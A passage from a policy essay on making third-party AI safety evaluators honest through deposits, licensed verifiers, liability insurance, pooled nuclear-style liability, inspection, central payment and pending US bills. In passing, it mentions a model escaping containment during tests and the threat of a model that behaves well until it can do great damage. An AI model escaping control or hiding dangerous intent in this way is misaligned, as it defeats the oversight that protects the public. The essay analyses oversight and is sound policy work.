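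## What could enlarge the bond or do its work?

A selfish evaluator does honest work only if the chance of discovery times its franchise value is at least as large as its gain from bad work. Reformers can therefore give evaluators more to lose, make discovery more likely, or reduce the gain. For example, an evaluator with a franchise worth $20 million and a 10% chance of discovery expects to lose $2 million by cutting corners, so it will cut them if that saves $3 million. Doubling either the franchise value or the chance of discovery would deter it by raising the expected loss to $4 million. Halving the saving to $1.5 million would also deter it.

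Doubling an evaluator's franchise and doubling the chance of discovering bad work can cost quite different amounts. Suppose the evaluator has yearly costs of $9 million and earns $1 million above them. To double its franchise, somebody would have to pay it another $1 million every year. If a repeat exposed bad work half the time, a second evaluator could double the chance of discovery by repeating about 22% of the work. That would cost $2 million a year at full price, or $500,000 if the second evaluator could reuse most of the first one's plans and code. Better detection is therefore not always cheaper, but repeats also catch honest mistakes, which a better-paid evaluator might go on making.

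### Money on deposit

An evaluator could deposit cash with a third party and forfeit it if an agreed judge found that it had done bad work. Unlike future fees, a deposit does not depend on clients staying. The audit firm with five clients worth $1 million each gave in to one of them because refusing would have cost it that client's $1 million, while giving in carried only a 10% risk of losing all five, an average loss of $500,000. A $5 million deposit would raise the amount at risk to $10 million, so giving in would also cost $1 million on average. Doubling the value of every client would not have helped, because it would also have doubled the cost of refusing.

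A deposit also works when an evaluator is about to close, because the evaluator still wants its money back. The holder would have to keep the deposit for some years after the final report, since bad work can take that long to surface. A $20 million deposit would cost the evaluator $600,000 a year if it earned three percentage points less than the evaluator could earn elsewhere.

The main difficulty with a deposit is deciding when the evaluator forfeits it. A developer that could claim the money would have a reason to make false accusations, so it should go to someone outside the dispute. A judge can recognise a suppressed finding fairly easily from drafts and emails, but would find it much harder to decide whether an evaluator did too little testing, because the field has few agreed standards. Deposits are therefore better suited to deterring evaluators from suppressing findings than from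 testing too little.

Most evaluators could not afford a large deposit. METR, for example, had net assets of $5.4 million in 2024. A foundation could put up the money instead, which would give it a financial reason to watch the evaluator closely, but the evaluator's own staff would feel the loss less.

Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed a similar arrangement for individuals in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974). An official would pay an entrance fee, receive the interest on it as extra salary, and get the fee back as a pension after an honest career. If an evaluator's employee could gain $100,000 by pleasing a developer, with a 10% chance of discovery, the fee would have to be $1 million, which at 5% interest would add $50,000 a year to the employee's pay. Few people could pay such a fee. An employer could achieve much the same by paying less at first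 and more later, but that would be difficult for evaluators, which already struggle to match developers' salaries. A pension also means little to someone who expects AI to transform the economy within a few years.

A minimum capital requirement is looser. The evaluator must own a certain amount but loses it only if somebody sues successfully, so the rule achieves little where evaluators are immune from lawsuits. Shavell points out that it can also exclude careful organisations with little money. In the earlier example, an evaluator would pay for the $1 million of testing only if it had at least $1 billion at stake, and requiring that much capital would exclude every specialist AI evaluator.

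### Licences worth losing

A licence that brings in more income than the work costs gives an evaluator something to lose. Proposals for independent verification organisations (IVOs) can be understood this way. IVOs are private bodies that the state would license to certify AI developers against safety outcomes it sets. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) describes several versions before criticising them. In Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets", developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and holds to account. Dean Ball compares his version, "private governance", to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom has turned it into model legislation.

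They argue that ordinary regulation is weak because officials understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and because rules written today may not suit next year's models. Private verifiers would be closer to the technology, and competition would push them to find better tests. The government would only have to choose the outcome and remove verifiers that failed to deliver it. According to Fathom, its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation likes the approach because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the law. An article in Fortune (2026) adds that a legal requirement would create a market and, with it, a profession. That would help evaluators, because many are small and Tech Policy Press calls their funding brittle.

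The argument is most convincing where a government can measure results. For example, it can count self-driving car crashes and take away the licence of a regulator whose clients' cars crash too often. Catastrophes are too rare to count, so the government would have to judge the quality of the verifier's work instead. Weil objects that the government needs verifiers because it lacks the expertise this would require. That is partly right, but inspecting a handful of verifiers should take far fewer experts than testing every model.

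Weil's other main objection is that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, so they could shop for a lenient one, as securities issuers did with rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The small number of leading developers makes this worse. Suppose there are five of similar size, each the only client of a different IVO. An IVO could lose all its business by refusing its client, so a selfish one would refuse only if its leniency were certain to be discovered. If a single IVO served all five developers, a 20% chance of discovery would be enough to make it refuse.

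Competition could therefore make verifiers less independent in this market. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* leaves open whether there should be one independent verification organization or several. It says competition suits voluntary checks for ordinary harms better than the compulsory checks it proposes for catastrophic risks.

But a government would hesitate to close its only verifier. American prosecutors faced a similar problem with KPMG in 2005, when they agreed to defer prosecuting it over illegal tax shelters. Many people feared then that a conviction would leave only three large audit firms.

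### Letting insurers take the verifier's place

Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurer do the verifying. An insurer that underestimates the risk has to pay the claims, and one that overestimates it loses the client to a rival. The insurer could hire the same specialists as an IVO, or pay an outside evaluator, who would then answer to a company that loses money if the assessment is wrong. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, but it would not need to know which models were safe.

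Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who needed honest assessments of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but a faulty product would injure their own customers, who therefore demand safe ones. By contrast, a rogue AI model might attack a company that had never dealt with its developer. Car insurance is a closer parallel because it covers harm to other people, and car insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

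Insurers can set a price without a long record of past losses. Weil notes that they insured satellite launches before such a record existed. Weil also suggests that they charge more when a developer is hard to assess, which would reward openness. Policies would last a year, and a major new training run would trigger another assessment.

Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurer, argues in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that an insurer also gains from work that helps several clients at once. A fireproof house protects its neighbours too, and a company that insures the whole street captures more of that benefit than the owner does. Similarly, an insurer with several AI developers as clients would have more reason to pay for a better test than an evaluator that protects only its own franchise.

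Compulsory insurance pays only when the client is liable, so it can only be as strong as the liability behind it. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025) favour liability because it "scales automatically with the risk".

Insurance does not scale in the same way. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per client, and that OpenAI could reportedly get only about $300 million of cover. More than 60 American insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. They fear that a single faulty model could cause thousands of losses at once, whereas insurance relies on most clients having no claim in a given year.

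Insurers may also discipline their clients less than Weil hopes. CSIS cites Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff's finding that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, and enforced their security requirements inconsistently. By reimbursing ransoms, insurers may even have helped finance the criminals. CSIS concludes that insurers need outside verification, and recommends licensing IVOs to provide it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to require developers that sell to the state to carry explicit cover.

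### How far nuclear insurance stretches

A government can arrange large sums to cover a rare disaster, as the United States has done for nuclear power. Private insurers would not cover American reactors on terms the utilities could afford, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Insurers then offered $60 million of cover for each reactor, and the government promised up to $500 million more. Since 2024, each site has had to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all roughly 95 reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a small surcharge. Together, the insurance and contributions come to about $16 billion.

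Compare what each party would save by paying for the $1 million of testing that cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%:

| Who bears the loss | Most they would pay | Expected saving from the test |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator in the earlier example | $20m | $20,000 |
| Specialist AI insurer at its upper limit | $50m | $50,000 |
| OpenAI's insurers together | $300m | $300,000 |
| Insurers of one nuclear site | $500m | $500,000 |
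| All the nuclear layers together | About $16bn | $10m |

Only the combined nuclear layers would justify the test. Even OpenAI's reported cover is too small by a factor of more than three.

But $16 billion is a ceiling. A reactor's owner and its insurers owe nothing beyond it, and Congress decides what further help victims receive. In 2016, the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at ¥21.5 trillion, then about $190 billion, or roughly twelve times the ceiling.

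Sharing the cost also weakens the incentive of the owner at fault. After a $10 billion accident, the site's insurers would pay $500 million and each reactor's share of the rest would be about $100 million. The careless owner would pay only about 1% of the harm, and the test would save it only $100,000. But the other owners would have good reason to monitor it. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and rates its members' plants. Shared liability was probably one reason, along with fear that another accident would close the whole industry.

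Weil proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which every frontier developer would be liable for a share of any catastrophe that one of them causes. This would work better with five developers than with 95 reactors. Each developer's share of the same $9.5 billion would be $1.9 billion, so the test would save each of them $1.9 million, and even a selfish developer would pay for it. The other developers should contribute only once the responsible one can no longer pay, because sharing the cost sooner would relieve it of damages it ought to bear alone.

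CSIS warns that it would be much harder with AI than with nuclear reactors to decide whether an event counted and who had to contribute. Reactors have known locations and operators, while customers build AI models into many different products.

Other schemes would raise the ceiling further. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that developers issue catastrophe bonds, whose investors collect high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure developers against disasters and charge each according to its risk, but concedes that governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks. Weil accepts that insurers would have no more reason than a paid auditor to assess the most extreme risks accurately, but thinks the precautions that prevent insurable losses, such as stronger containment during tests, would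 mostly prevent catastrophes too. That is plausible for escapes like the one from OpenAI's tests in July, but less so for a model that behaves well until it can do enormous damage.

### A better chance of being caught

In the earlier example, an inspector with a 10% chance of noticing missing tests cut the bond needed to deter skimping from $1 billion to $10 million. No realistic deposit or licence could enlarge the bond a hundredfold, so inspection is probably the best remedy for skimping.

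Brundage and colleagues, including Ball, Weil and staff from METR and Apollo Research, propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could revoke an evaluator's accreditation. It would be modelled on the regulator that inspects American audit firms, and the government would have the final say on its standards. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund published assessments of how good individual audits are. The record in financial auditing is encouraging. The gap in quality between American audit firms narrowed during a period of regular inspections, though the inspections may not have been the cause.

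An inspector has to know what the evaluator should have done. It can easily check whether promised tests took place, but it is harder to notice that a test is missing when nobody thought of it. Publishing methods helps because other researchers can then point out what is missing. METR did this when it released three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol and explained how they differed. But a developer could also train its next model to pass a published test. Brundage and colleagues want procedures to be transparent and reproducible where feasible, with the criteria protected from gaming. Evaluators might achieve both by publishing how a test works while keeping the questions secret.

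Repeat testing needs less agreement about standards, because two evaluators can compare results. It works best if a different organisation repeats the tests and the first evaluator does not know which jobs will be checked. If both evaluators use the same methods, they can miss the same flaw.

Insiders can also reveal misconduct, especially when an evaluator has buried a finding. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 cases at large American companies and found that employees revealed about 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors. In healthcare, where a whistleblower can often claim part of the money the government recovers, employees revealed 41%. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes new protections in Illinois that require large developers to run an anonymous reporting system and give monthly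 updates to each employee who reports a concern. These rules are aimed at developers' staff, but an evaluator's own employees may be the first to know that it has softened a report.

### Less to gain from pleasing the developer

A developer has less power over an evaluator when someone else chooses and pays the evaluator. In the example of five developers with one IVO each, every IVO risked its whole income by refusing its client. If a public body assigned the work and paid for it from a levy on all developers, an IVO would lose nothing by refusing, and even a small chance of discovery would deter it from giving in. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also propose standard contract terms, to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and cooling-off periods for people who move between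 developers and auditors.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this kind of reform in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Factories in Gujarat, India, normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and those firms often reported readings just below the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a set fee from a central fund, and repeated some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

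This is the best evidence for any remedy in this section, although the experiment does not show which of the changes mattered most. A second team can check a pollution reading by measuring smoke from the same chimney, but two careful evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Unless somebody also checked evaluators' work, central payment would probably do more to stop them from yielding to pressure than to make them investigate more thoroughly.

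Evaluators would have reason to please whoever assigns their work. A government that wants its country's developers to stay ahead might prefer lenient evaluators and could stop giving work to strict ones. The developer would still control access to its systems unless the law guaranteed it. Assignment may also force an evaluator that has spent months learning one developer's systems to hand over to one that doesn't know them.

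A simpler option is to ban evaluators from selling developers anything besides evaluations. This would remove temptations like the $10 million software order in the earlier example, which nobody would recognise as a reward. Companies such as Apollo Research would lose some customers and might come to depend more on evaluation fees, so the ban would work best alongside central payment.

### Penalties that arrive before the disaster

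Deposits, licences and insurance do not work if the failure leaves nobody to enforce them, and a licence is worth less even before a failure if the market may soon end. The remedy therefore has to take effect before the catastrophe. Weil argues that courts should award punitive damages for near misses, set high enough to make a developer pay for the risk of the catastrophe it nearly caused. If an incident had a 1% chance of turning into a $10 billion disaster, the damages would be $100 million, which a large developer could pay. Courts would find it difficult to estimate that probability.

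The same idea would work for evaluators if a regulator could punish careless work without waiting for harm. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the government to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified were not acceptably safe, even if no disaster had occurred. An IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. Protecting IVOs that report honestly should reduce the temptation to stay silent or avoid looking for problems. But the bill defines acceptable safety as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk, and experts could argue indefinitely about whether a model meets that standard.

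### What lawmakers have chosen so far

In none of the four main American schemes does someone other than the developer choose the evaluator:

| Scheme | Status | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Capital or insurance required of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer | None in the licensing provisions |
| California's SB 813, original version | Failed | Developer, from bodies the attorney general had designated | Developer | None in the committee's outline |
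| Connecticut's pilot | July 2027 to June 2030 | Developer, from up to five approved IVOs | The law does not say | None |
| Illinois's audits | From January 2028 | Developer | Developer | None among the main requirements |

The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it went to committee on 23 July. Its IVO rules would cover developers that had earned over $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI in the previous three years. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not veto a finding. Developers could redact the public version, but officials could review the redactions. The government could also order another assessment to check an IVO's findings.

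These provisions would make discovery more likely and suppression harder, but the bill also removes most of an IVO's legal liability. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A small evaluator could hardly accept the work without some such protection. But an IVO that merely skimped on its evaluations could therefore lose its licence and reputation, but would not have to pay damages. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry objections to what critics called an "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft.

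California's SB 813 would originally have made developers immune from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Weil points out that such immunity encourages developers to do only what earns the certificate. By mid-2026, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill instead proposed a state commission to set standards for AI auditors. That version was closer to the inspection that Brundage and colleagues recommend, but it did not pass either.

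Connecticut chose a weaker reward. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), a developer sued for injury or property damage of the kind the IVO checked for can use its certificate as evidence, unless it acted recklessly or misled the IVO. The certificate does not decide the case, and it does not help the developer against the state. The state can withdraw its approval of an IVO if a verified model causes the kind of harm the IVO claimed to prevent and the harm reveals a serious weakness in the IVO's methods. The limit of five IVOs could make approval more valuable, but an IVO has little to lose if its approval is withdrawn, because the scheme is voluntary and due to end in 2030.

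Of the three states with frontier AI safety laws (California, New York and Illinois), only Illinois requires independent audits. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Illinois law prohibits the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and prohibits fees that depend on the audit's result. A developer therefore can't openly reward a favourable report, but it can still reward one by hiring the same auditor again the next year.

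The Illinois audits examine whether a developer complies with its obligations. A second auditor can check that fairly easily, so carelessness is more likely to be discovered. The IVOs in the FRONTIER Act would judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough, a harder question that matters more for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the Illinois law among those whose rules the federal bill is meant to displace. The bill would require its own yearly compliance audits on similar terms, and the developer would still choose the auditor.
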